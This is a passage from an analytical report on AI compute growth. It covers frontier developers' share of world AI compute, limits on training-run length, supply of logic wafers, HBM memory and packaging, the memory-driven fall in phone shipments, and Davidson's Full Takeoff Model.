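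The estimates leave out the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks this could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, which would add less than three percentage points to the five developers' share. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no part of Microsoft's revenue from this service, so there is now less reason to count it. Anthropic's figure already includes similar computing at its cloud partners, because Anthropic pays for it. The estimates also leave out Chinese laboratories, because the first edition covers only the largest American developers, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

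### How the leaders would use up the room

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year, while the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI applies these rates to OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used 15% to 20% of AI compute at the end of that year. If they start with 20%, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five years.

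The five developers together have less room to grow because they start from a higher share. If the world's operating AI compute tripled in 2025, their share rose from about 27% to 38% that year. If their compute grows 4× a year and the total grows 3×, they would reach 100% after 3.3 years, in the spring of 2029. They would reach it around the end of 2027 if the total grew only 2.5× a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2026. It would take more than six years if the total grew 3× a year but the five slowed to 3.5×.

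The developers would run short of new chips before they had taken over all the old ones. The next table continues the case in which the developers' computing grows 4× a year and the total grows 3×.

| Year | Five developers' share of AI compute at year's end | Share of the year's added capacity that they take |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (estimate) | 38% | 44% |
| 2026 | 51% | 57% |
| 2027 | 68% | 77% |
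| 2028 | 91% | 102% |

In 2028 they would need slightly more capacity than the world added, so they would have to take over chips other companies were already using.

The leading AI companies have the plans and money to keep expanding for now. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple its spending in 2025. OpenAI also expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its electrical capacity will have grown 2.5× a year, and its computing power faster still. Revenue is growing fast enough to pay for much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

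Epoch AI expects progress to continue after the room for growth runs out, but in a "new regime" in which the leading developers slow their growth in computing power, use most of the world's AI compute, or both. Even if spending on chips stopped rising, the world's stock of AI compute would keep growing for years, because companies would still buy chips and each generation would be better than the last. But Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year for the leading developers to keep growing their computing power 4× a year without taking a larger share of the total.

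### Doubts about the growth rates

The comparison of 4× with 3× depends on very few figures. OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity for only three dates, each rounded to a tenth of a gigawatt, so the capacity could have grown anywhere from 2.2× to 4.3× in 2024. Epoch AI concedes that this is too little data to draw stable trend lines.

Estimates of OpenAI's growth in 2025 depend on the method. The electricity figures imply growth of 4.5×. Estimates based on spending give 0.51 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later, which is growth of 3.2×. That is barely faster than the total grew, and at that rate OpenAI's share would take about nine years to double. Epoch AI prefers the electricity method because it needs fewer assumptions to give a figure for a particular date. However, the two methods' error ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't settle which growth rate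 is right.

The other growth rates have similar problems. Anthropic's 5.7× comes from comparing a spending-based estimate for 2024 with an electricity-based one for 2025, while its reported spending grew 2.7× between the two years. Meta's operating fleet grew about 3.1×, roughly as much as the world's. Its laboratory's computing appears to have grown 4× because Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory's part of the fleet rose from 45% to 52% and that Meta began renting some chips for the laboratory. The assumption is reasonable, since Meta hired heavily for frontier AI in 2025, but it isn't independent evidence that the frontier share is rising.

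### Whether the remaining compute is available

The five leading developers may not be able to get all the compute they don't yet use. On the central estimates, Google and Meta used about 1.6 million H100e, a tenth of the world's operating AI compute, for recommender systems and other internal purposes outside frontier AI. Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to keep the chips that support it. If the five developers could never take over that tenth, they would reach their ceiling after 3.0 years instead of 3.3.

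Cloud companies have also committed much of their capacity to other customers in long contracts, typically for five years, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. But contracts for old chips don't commit new ones, and when the stock of chips triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips at the end of that year are new.

Little of the remaining compute seems to be unused. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the industry still wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand, although the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is probably near, and that everyday users would then move to smaller models while the price of the best ones rose. The frontier share can still rise while compute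 is scarce, since OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid smaller companies, but each additional percentage point costs them more.

### What the deals of 2026 show

Some of the largest deals of 2026 were between rivals. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Anthropic's deal raises the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves the total for the five developers unchanged. Google's deal also leaves that total unchanged if DeepMind uses the chips.

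These deals were expensive. If Google's chips are of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, they also amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying about $4.50 an hour for each. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for three-year rentals. Spending on computing can therefore grow faster than the computing power it buys, so the most recent evidence, which tracks spending, may overstate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that, as of November 2026, spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025.

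Data-centre capacity is a more direct measure. The large sites that Epoch AI lists with Anthropic as a user held about 0.70 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 1.46 million at the end of May 2026, a 2.1× increase in five months. The May figure includes Colossus 1; without it, the increase was 1.7×. If the world's AI compute grows 2–3× during 2026, it would have grown 1.3–1.6× over the same five months.

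The sites listed for OpenAI, several of which Microsoft also uses, also grew 1.7×, from 0.98 to 1.69 million H100e. Both companies therefore seem to have gained share in early 2026, though OpenAI's gain may have been small. The comparison is rough because the list covers only large sites, which may be growing faster than the rest of each company's fleet.

Anthropic has also arranged capacity for later years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt to fund the company's expansion, covering more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and five data centres totalling 1.43 GW. The chip supplier and the lead investors call the TPU deal the first in a programme of more than 20 GW through 2028 for several developers, including OpenAI. At the efficiency of Google's TPUs in 2025, 20 GW would be about 20 million H100e, more than all the AI compute in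 operation at the end of 2025. But if total AI compute triples every year, it will pass 400 million H100e by the end of 2028, and the programme would supply only about 5% of it, or perhaps 10% with more efficient chips. The deals announced so far are therefore much too small to show that the leaders will take most AI compute by then.

Chip production is also rising in response to the orders. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, which is more than Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

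### The limit on longer training runs

Developers have enlarged their training runs partly by making them last longer, which also cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates from data on 38 leading language models that training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, although on a logarithmic scale 1.4× a year is only about a fifth of total growth of 5× a year.

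A longer run isn't always better, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose that a model has to be ready on a fixed date. A run of L years must then start L years earlier, with the hardware and algorithms of that time. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3× a year and that a dollar buys about 1.35× as much computing power each year, for a combined improvement of 4.05×. The effective size of the run is then proportional to:

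L × 4.05^(−L)

This expression is largest when L = 1 / ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. In a shorter run the chips have too little time to work, and in a longer one the developer is left using older technology. The best length depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. It is about 12 months if algorithms improve 2× a year, and less than 6 months if they improve 6× a year.

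On current trends, Epoch AI expects the longest training runs to reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips for each run, in larger data centres or in several at once.

An earlier draft from 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, put the limit on training duration at one year. It estimated that the computing power used for frontier runs had grown 2.4× a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia chips had grown 2.3×. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can keep training computation growing at its old rate only by adding hardware faster than before. Their hardware would then grow faster than the world's stock, so they would use a larger share of it. The finished version keeps the argument about duration but drops the comparison with Nvidia's chips.

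The comparison was shaky in any case, because the same draft gives a second estimate of growth in computing power. Dividing each run's computation by its duration, for 19 models, gives growth of 3.2× a year, with an interval of 2.3× to 4.3×. The draft doesn't explain why this differs from 2.4×. At 2.4×, frontier runs were barely gaining on the stock of Nvidia chips, but at 3.2× their share of it was rising by 39% a year.

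More recent figures support the draft's conclusion better than its own numbers do. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year. Longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4, and without them growth would have been about 3.6× a year, close to the 3.3× for all AI compute. The largest runs therefore outgrew the total almost entirely because they lasted longer. When runs stop getting longer, their growth would fall to about 3.6× a year unless developers give a larger share of their chips to each run.

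### How large a single run could be

The largest known training run probably used about 1% of AI compute, so the share used by a single run could still rise a good deal. Colossus 2 alone has had about 1.1 million H100e since the middle of 2026, or 4% to 5% of the estimated world total at that time. A nine-month run using the whole cluster, at a fifth of the chips' rated speed, would perform about 10²⁸ operations, 20 times as many as Grok 4's training.

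A developer would have to give up other work to do this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. Its research computing has therefore grown more slowly than its total computing, and is divided between experiments and the largest training run.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed that one company could use 10% to 40% of the world's supply for a training run spread across many sites. This looks generous, since OpenAI's whole fleet was 11% of AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company with that share used half of its fleet for a single run, the training-run share could rise about fivefold from 1%. The largest run could then keep growing 5× a year for almost four years while AI compute grew 3.3× a year, even if the frontier share stopped rising.

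## The view that much production can still be taken from other uses

Even if the leading developers come to use all AI compute, AI compute can grow faster than the chip industry as long as factories keep switching from phone and computer chips to AI chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated that Nvidia's data-centre chips used about 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers. It argued that production of these chips could in theory rise roughly 100-fold if manufacturers diverted capacity from iPhones, laptops and other products.

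Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated Nvidia's share of leading-edge chip production from its sales. Nvidia was selling the equivalent of about a million A100s a year, which needed around 20,000 wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, and its rival Samsung together produced about 2 million wafers a year on 5-nanometre processes, so Nvidia's share was 1%. Because many of Nvidia's chips came from older 7-nanometre lines, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubled the total, which reduced the share to 0.5%. They thought this was probably right to within a factor of ten. A rise from 0.5% to 100% would be 200-fold, so their 100-fold figure amounts to giving Nvidia half of all leading-edge production.

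Their essay argues that AI able to do nearly all human work is very unlikely by 2043, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily chip production could grow. But they counted only logic wafers, the silicon that does the calculations. An AI chip also needs special memory and packaging.

### How an AI chip is put together

Nvidia's H100 has a single logic die, a piece of silicon measuring 814 square millimetres, with six places around it for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100's SXM version has 16-gigabyte stacks in five of these places, for a total of 80 gigabytes, and a blank piece of silicon in the sixth for structural support.

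The die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which connects them far more densely than conventional packaging can. TSMC calls its process for joining them CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that only a few companies supply these parts. TSMC makes the logic and does the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

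TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale of the completed chip, and packaging starts about two weeks later. If packaging fails, the manufacturer has to throw away the logic die and the memory with it. Spare logic can't make up for missing memory, so the number of chips depends on whichever input runs out first:

chips = the smallest of (logic supply / logic per chip), (memory supply / memory per chip) and (packaging supply / packaging per chip)

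### What the 2025 figures allow

Epoch AI has estimated how much of each input went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. It started with its figures for chip sales and added chips the companies had made but not yet sold. Nvidia alone reportedly held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then multiplied the number of chips of each model by the logic, memory and packaging one chip needs, allowing for defects.

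Epoch AI estimates the total supply of advanced logic by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre process families (N3 and N5) by typical wafer prices. It scales the result up slightly because TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. This gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the period in which manufacturers made the logic for 2025's chips. For HBM, Epoch AI relies on Micron's statements that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it uses industry reports of TSMC's monthly capacity.

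Epoch AI first estimated that the four designers used about 12% of advanced logic but over 90% of both CoWoS packaging and HBM. It later revised these shares by accounting for unsold chips in more detail. The last column of the table shows how much the four designers' output could rise if they took all the remaining supply of one input and had enough of the other two.

| Input | First estimate for 2025 | Revised estimate for 2025 | Revised estimate, last quarter of 2025 | Possible rise in output |
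|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 12% | 10% | – | 8–10× |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | 87% | 84% | 1.1–1.2× |
| HBM | over 90% | 90% | 97% | 1.0–1.1× |

The industry was making about 11 million AI chips a year in 2025. The world's entire supply of advanced logic wafers would have been enough for about 90 million, but its entire supply of HBM stacks only for about 12 million. Taking more logic wafers from other uses would therefore have added almost no AI chips until the supply of memory and packaging grew.

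The HBM estimate is close to that of the market researcher TrendForce, whose shares for the four designers add up to 95%, which would leave even less HBM to take from other uses. However, Epoch AI measures HBM by value, so the four designers' share of physical memory could be somewhat different if they buy more expensive types than other customers do.

Hardly any of the remaining HBM was going into phones or laptops, because memory companies make it almost exclusively for AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* does not track several AI chip designers, including Huawei, Meta and Microsoft. If Nvidia bought HBM that Huawei would otherwise have used, AI compute would move from one developer to another, and machine learning's share of computing would stay the same.

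In 2025, the four designers spent 2.6 times as much on HBM as in 2024. The market grew by a factor of 1.9, and their share of it rose from about two-thirds to 90%, a factor of 1.3. Part of the rise in share occurred because Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect in December 2024 and could buy much less afterwards. With 90% of the market, the four designers cannot gain share at that rate again.

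The calculation assumes a fixed amount of memory per chip, which designers could reduce but have so far increased. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100. A Blackwell chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so memory per H100 equivalent has risen from 80 to 115 gigabytes. If designers returned to 80 gigabytes per H100 equivalent, the same supply of HBM would support 1.4 times as much computing power. However, the chips would be less useful for running large models, which need a lot of data close to the processor.

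Packaging has become less of a problem. TSMC's CoWoS capacity roughly doubled during 2025, and industry reports used by Epoch AI point to another increase of about 40% during 2026. Chip designers can also send some packaging to other companies or use a competing process from Intel, but memory is harder to replace.

### Turning ordinary memory lines over to AI

HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones, PCs and servers, and the same three companies make both. They can convert production lines between the two, so AI can take memory production away from other products. But Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimate that HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that manufacturers are introducing in 2026. S&P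 Global (2026) reports that a Micron executive put the ratio at more than three and rising.

Chiam and colleagues also calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. But manufacturers give up three or four bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM they make instead, so the released capacity would meet a smaller share of that demand. The table includes this correction, and its last row extends the estimate to a world that makes no consumer devices.

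| Fall in consumer device shipments | Ordinary memory released (billion gigabits) | Extra HBM at 3 to 1 | Extra HBM at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27.7 | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 55.4 | 53% | 40% |
| 100% | 110.8 | 105% | 79% |

Giving up consumer electronics entirely would only about double the supply of HBM.

Servers use much of the world's memory other than HBM, and AI companies need a lot of that server memory themselves. By the same figures, HBM makes up about 9% of all DRAM by bits, but 23% to 28% by wafer capacity. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, the successors to its Blackwell systems, each central processor has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as in the previous generation. Each processor is paired with two Rubin chips, which have 288 gigabytes of HBM each. If HBM takes three or four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary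 memory, it accounts for only 53% to 60% of the wafer capacity used for the rack's memory.

If AI companies took every memory wafer in the world and used it in racks like these, the supply of HBM would rise by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3, and there would be no new memory for phones, PCs or anyone else's servers. At a growth rate of 3.3× a year, AI compute would need that increase in less than a year if memory per operation stayed the same.

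Memory companies also have less reason to convert their lines than they did in 2025. HBM used to earn them higher margins than ordinary memory, but according to Chiam and colleagues, rising prices for ordinary memory have closed or reversed the gap. Micron had allocated its entire 2026 supply of HBM by the end of 2025, before much of the increase in ordinary memory prices. According to S&P Global, Micron's quarterly results in June 2026 showed a gross margin of 84.9% across all products. If AI companies want manufacturers to convert more lines, they will probably have to offer more for HBM in the negotiations over 2027 prices. They would then be bidding partly against their own demand for ordinary memory, which also goes into AI servers.

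For now, AI is taking up most of the growth in memory production rather than displacing large parts of existing production. Chiam and colleagues find that total DRAM wafer capacity is still rising but that HBM absorbs most of the increase.

### Advanced logic in 2026

AI's use of advanced logic rose sharply in 2026, when the main families of AI chips moved to N3. Phone and PC companies had been the main customers for N3 since production began in 2023, and Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four AI chip designers combined. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027.

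These percentages differ greatly from Epoch AI's 12% because they measure something different. Epoch AI's figure is for 2025, when most AI chips still used N5, and it divides AI's wafers by the combined output of N3 and N5. It also counts only the AI chips of four designers. The SemiAnalysis figure covers N3 alone and includes the central processors and networking chips in AI data centres. The 2026 transition put nearly all new AI designs on the same production lines, so AI's share of those lines rose much faster than its share of all advanced logic.

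N3 made up about 41% of combined N3 and N5 output at the end of 2025, so AI's 60% share of N3 is about 24% of the combined output. Nvidia still ships more Blackwell chips, which use an N5 process, than Rubin chips in 2026. If AI's use of N5 stays near its 2025 level, it adds about 9 percentage points. By this rough calculation, AI uses about a third of all advanced logic and could at most triple its use by taking the rest.

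Most of the room that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw in 2023 has therefore gone. The change from 0.5% to a third overstates how much AI has displaced, because their 0.5% covered only Nvidia and included 7-nanometre wafers in the total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia used about 280,000 advanced wafers in 2025, 14 times as many as in early 2023.

Further reallocation would have to come mainly from phones. Chiam and colleagues expect phone companies to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If TSMC redirected 5% of these to AI, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin chips or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7s. If it redirected 25%, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 310,000 TPU v7s in the first quarter of 2026.

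A 25% cut in the wafers used for phones would free about 109,000. If N3 output for the year is four times SemiAnalysis's estimate for the last quarter of 2025, AI already gets about 900,000 wafers, so the cut would give it 12% more. Taking all the phone wafers would give it 48% more. The freed wafers may yield more chips than SemiAnalysis's figures suggest, since 0.7 million Rubins from 109,000 wafers is only six or seven per wafer, while Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply nearly 30 AI chips per wafer. Rubin's larger silicon area explains some of the difference, and SemiAnalysis may also be allowing for the N3 processors and switches that go with each chip.

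The extra chips would also need memory. For 0.7 million Rubins, manufacturers would have to supply about 5% more HBM than the year's expected demand, plus 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory per chip. That is about as much memory production as an 8% to 10% fall in consumer device shipments would free up. A 25% cut in phone logic is therefore feasible as far as memory is concerned, if consumers buy fewer devices and memory companies haven't already promised the freed capacity to someone else.

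TSMC has strong reasons to favour AI customers, who account for most of its growth. SemiAnalysis calculates that phones' share of TSMC's revenue has fallen from 46% to 29%, while the share of high-performance computing, which includes AI, has risen from 36% to 58%. TSMC also has more orders than it can fill. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes its chief executive, C. C. Wei, telling investors in January 2026 that cloud companies saw TSMC's silicon, not electricity, as the bottleneck.

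Estimates of the shortage vary widely. In November 2025, Wei said that advanced capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* roughly estimates demand at only 110% to 120% of capacity, which would mean TSMC turns away 9% to 17% of orders. The lower estimate is probably closer to the current amount of displacement, because customers' plans may never become firm orders and a supplier has an interest in stressing how scarce its product is.

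Phone companies are moving their best processors to N2, TSMC's newest process, which will relieve some of the pressure on N3. This move is part of the reason SemiAnalysis expects AI to use 86% of N3 in 2027. AI companies can therefore take over N3 lines without phone companies giving up advanced chips altogether. AI chip designers will also move to N2, which AMD is already using for the computing part of its MI400, so AI and phone companies are likely to compete for N2 as well.

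### What has happened to phones

AI demand has affected phones much more than forecasters expected. The market research firm IDC has repeatedly cut its forecast for 2026 smartphone shipments (Kundu, *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch*, 2026; The Straits Times, *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*, 2026; FutureFive New Zealand, *IDC forecasts record smartphone shipment slump in 2026*, 2026). In their latest full-year forecast, IDC's analysts expect shipments to fall 16.7% (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026).

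| Date of IDC's forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | down 0.9% to 5.2% | – |
| February 2026 | down 12.9% | $523 |
| June 2026 | down 13.9% | $550 |
| August 2026 | down 16.7% | $581 |

IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone shipments fell 22% year on year to 255.3 million in the third quarter, the steepest such fall IDC has recorded. Memory costs had risen about 350% in a year and were still rising, although much more slowly than in the previous quarters. IDC doesn't expect the market to recover before 2028. AI demand is the main cause, but the war between the United States and Iran has also contributed by making oil and transport more expensive.

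IDC's August forecast has the average phone price rising 27.6% and shipments falling 16.7%, so total spending on phones would be about 6% higher than in 2025. The average is rising partly because cheap models are disappearing, but consumers as a group are still paying more for fewer phones. This suggests that AI companies will have to pay steadily higher prices to take more capacity from phones.

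The losses are concentrated at the bottom of the market. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa but 6.3% in North America. Companies sold 171 million phones under $100, and IDC has said that such phones will become "permanently uneconomical". Apple secured its memory supply early, and IDC forecast in June that iPhone shipments would fall 5.2%, compared with 20% for Android phones.

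That pattern limits what AI companies gain. If all consumer devices fell by 16.7%, the table of memory savings implies that manufacturers could make 13% to 18% more HBM. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because the phones that are no longer made tend to contain less memory than the ones that remain. SemiAnalysis also believed in March that memory companies had already planned for a fall of 10% to 15%, so only the part of the fall beyond that is new.

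The gain in advanced logic is smaller still. iPhones and the best Android phones use chips made on TSMC's N3 process, while cheap phones use processors from older lines. Losing 171 million phones under $100 would therefore free almost no capacity that Nvidia or Google could use for their latest chips. If N3 phone production fell in line with Apple's 5.2%, TSMC could make about 0.1 million more Rubins, as in SemiAnalysis's 5% case.

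### Where the practical ceiling lies

Phone companies cannot easily outbid AI chip makers for logic wafers, because the wafers make up so little of an AI chip's price. Epoch AI estimates that an H200's components cost $3,480, and finds that logic accounts for about 13% of component costs across AI chips, which would be around $450 for an H200. Nvidia was selling the chip for at least $25,000 in 2024, so doubling the wafer price would raise the chip's cost by less than 2% of its selling price.

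An N3 wafer costs about $20,000. If it yields 500 phone processors, the wafer cost is $40 per processor, and doubling the wafer price would add 7% to the price of an average phone. AI companies can afford that increase more easily, but it is not enough to force phone makers out of the market. The increase would be a smaller percentage of the price of an iPhone, and Apple has protected itself with long-term commitments. Apple's purchase obligations have grown from $8.7 billion to $71 billion, according to SemiAnalysis.

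Unlike wafers, memory makes up a large part of the cost of both AI chips and the products that compete with them for supply. Its share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, so a rise in memory prices affects AI companies much more than a rise in wafer prices. They have still been able to outbid the makers of cheap phones, but to get more memory they have to bid against the makers of increasingly expensive products with larger margins.

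Much of the chip industry's capacity cannot make AI processors. A line that makes car controllers or power chips on older equipment cannot switch to the N3 process. Even moving a chip between N3 and N5 requires adapting its design, so Nvidia cannot simply shift Blackwell production to whichever line has space. Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, reports that AI demand has spread to networking and power-management chips and is tightening supply on older lines too.

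AI data centres also need many of these supporting chips, as well as storage. The central processors and main switches in Nvidia's new racks all use N3. Training models through trial and error and preparing data for them also need more central processors, so the number per AI chip is rising. SemiAnalysis includes many of these parts in AI's 60% of N3, so accelerators alone have a smaller share. Even if AI took all advanced logic production, some of it would go into chips that do little machine-learning arithmetic.

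Businesses outside AI also have to replace their servers. SemiAnalysis expects many cloud and corporate machines to reach the end of their service lives over the next few years, and the banks and shops that depend on them can pay more for memory than the buyers of a $100 phone. The shortage is already affecting other consumer products. Kundu reports higher prices for graphics cards, solid-state drives and hard disks, and says Sony may delay its next PlayStation until 2028 or 2029.

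No one has directly measured how high AI's share can go, but the fall in phone shipments gives some idea of how hard a given level would be to reach. If AI has a third of advanced logic in 2026, other users would have to give up a quarter of their wafers for its share to reach 50%, and half for it to reach 67%. Even a quarter would be a severe cut, since phone shipments are falling by a sixth in what IDC calls the worst year on record, and shipments of phones with the most advanced processors are falling by much less. By this standard, Europe 2031's assumption that AI might take half of advanced lithography capacity looks reasonable, but a two-thirds share would require much larger cuts to premium phones, PCs and ordinary servers than any seen so far.

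If AI's share rose from a third to between 50% and 67%, AI would get 1.5 to 2 times as many logic wafers from the same total output. Spread over three years, this would add 14% to 26% a year to the growth of AI's wafer supply. That would be useful but small compared with the recent growth in AI compute of 3.3× a year. AI companies would get the full benefit only if the supply of HBM kept up.

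## The view that total computing will grow to meet demand

Once there is little left to take from phones and servers, machine learning can grow quickly only if the world makes more computing hardware in total. Optimists expect this to happen because AI companies will pay for it.

This view rests partly on arithmetic. Total computing grows by the average of the growth factors for machine learning and everything else, weighted by their shares. If machine learning has 90% of the world's computing and grows 4× in a year while the rest stays the same, the total grows 3.7×. The total's growth then depends largely on machine learning's growth, as in the S-curve example. But by the same arithmetic, if supply is tight and factories can expand the total by only 1.5×, machine learning can grow by no more than about 1.6× unless it takes computing from other uses.

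Factories also have to expand more to double AI's chip supply as AI's share of production rises. When Nvidia used 0.5% of leading-edge wafers, manufacturers could have doubled its supply by making 0.5% more. When AI uses roughly a third of advanced logic wafers, doubling its supply without cutting anyone else's takes roughly a third more. AI's rapid growth since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that it can grow as fast once it is the largest customer.

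### From revenue to factories

AI companies spend their revenue, along with money from investors, on chips. Chip makers use the money from these sales to pay for factories and research. The factories make more chips and the research makes each chip better, so AI companies can train larger models and serve more users, which brings in more revenue. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is rising quickly, so they currently have plenty of new money to spend.

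Capable AI could strengthen this process by doing part of the research on chips and algorithms, and by raising output across the economy, which would leave more money for chips. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates both effects with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

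The model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. It weights each task by its economic value in 2020.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

At each step in time, the model calculates the size of the largest training run in "effective compute", which counts operations and adjusts them for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = algorithm quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

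Larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks. In the best-guess scenario in Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run equivalent to 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after one equivalent to 10³⁶.

The model then uses this level of automation in three production functions, which are equations that turn inputs into output. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the inputs to each are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. Davidson gives a simplified equation for goods and services:

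Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

Y is world output, K is physical capital, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI workers, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI does. When f is 0, doubling labour raises output by 41% and extra AI adds nothing. When f is 0.2, doubling the AI workforce raises output by 7%. In the full model, the tasks that AI cannot do limit output more.

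World output, in turn, determines how much computing capacity the world can add:

capacity next year = capacity this year + world output × fraction spent on chips × computing power per dollar

Any growth that AI adds to the economy therefore raises spending on chips. If world output starts growing 7% a year instead of 3%, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

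In the model, investors are assumed to "wake up" when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, the labour and capital in hardware research grow 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour in software research grows 25% instead of 20%. The number of chips made grows 22% a year. These rates are continuous, so 22% growth multiplies the number of chips by e^0.22, or about 1.25, each year.

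Davidson reached 22% by averaging the midpoints of three ranges. He took 15–30% from the growth of TSMC's revenue, 20–30% from munitions production in the Second World War, and 10–25% from the time needed to build a chip factory. He considered this evidence weakly relevant, but would have been surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. He was unconvinced by the 30% growth of the AI chip market because he thought it probably came from AI chips displacing other chips. His 22% is therefore a suitable estimate for a world in which machine learning's share has stopped rising.

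### The limit on the largest run

The model does not separate AI's computing from other computing, so it does not include a machine-learning share. Davidson calls this a weakness. The model does limit the largest training run to a share of computing, but that share is of all the world's computing, not just AI's.

Davidson thinks the largest run could realistically use about 10% of the operations that the world's chips could perform in a year. His example is a developer that uses 30% of the world's computing for four months. This estimate is generous, because chips in training runs work well below their rated speed. If they ran at a fifth of their rated speed, the run in his example would perform only 2% of the year's possible operations. To reach 10% at that speed, the developer would need half the world's chips for a year.

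Davidson calculated the remaining room for growth from an estimate by Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn put the world's yearly capacity at 2 × 10²⁸ operations for separate graphics processors alone, and 2 × 10²⁹ with phones and other slower devices included. Ten per cent of world capacity is therefore 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ operations. PaLM, the largest publicly known training run in mid-2022, used about 2 × 10²⁴, so the largest run's share could have risen 1,000- to 10,000-fold before reaching that level. Davidson expected the remaining room to shrink to between 10- and 100-fold by 2030, as developers enlarged their training runs much faster than total computing grew.

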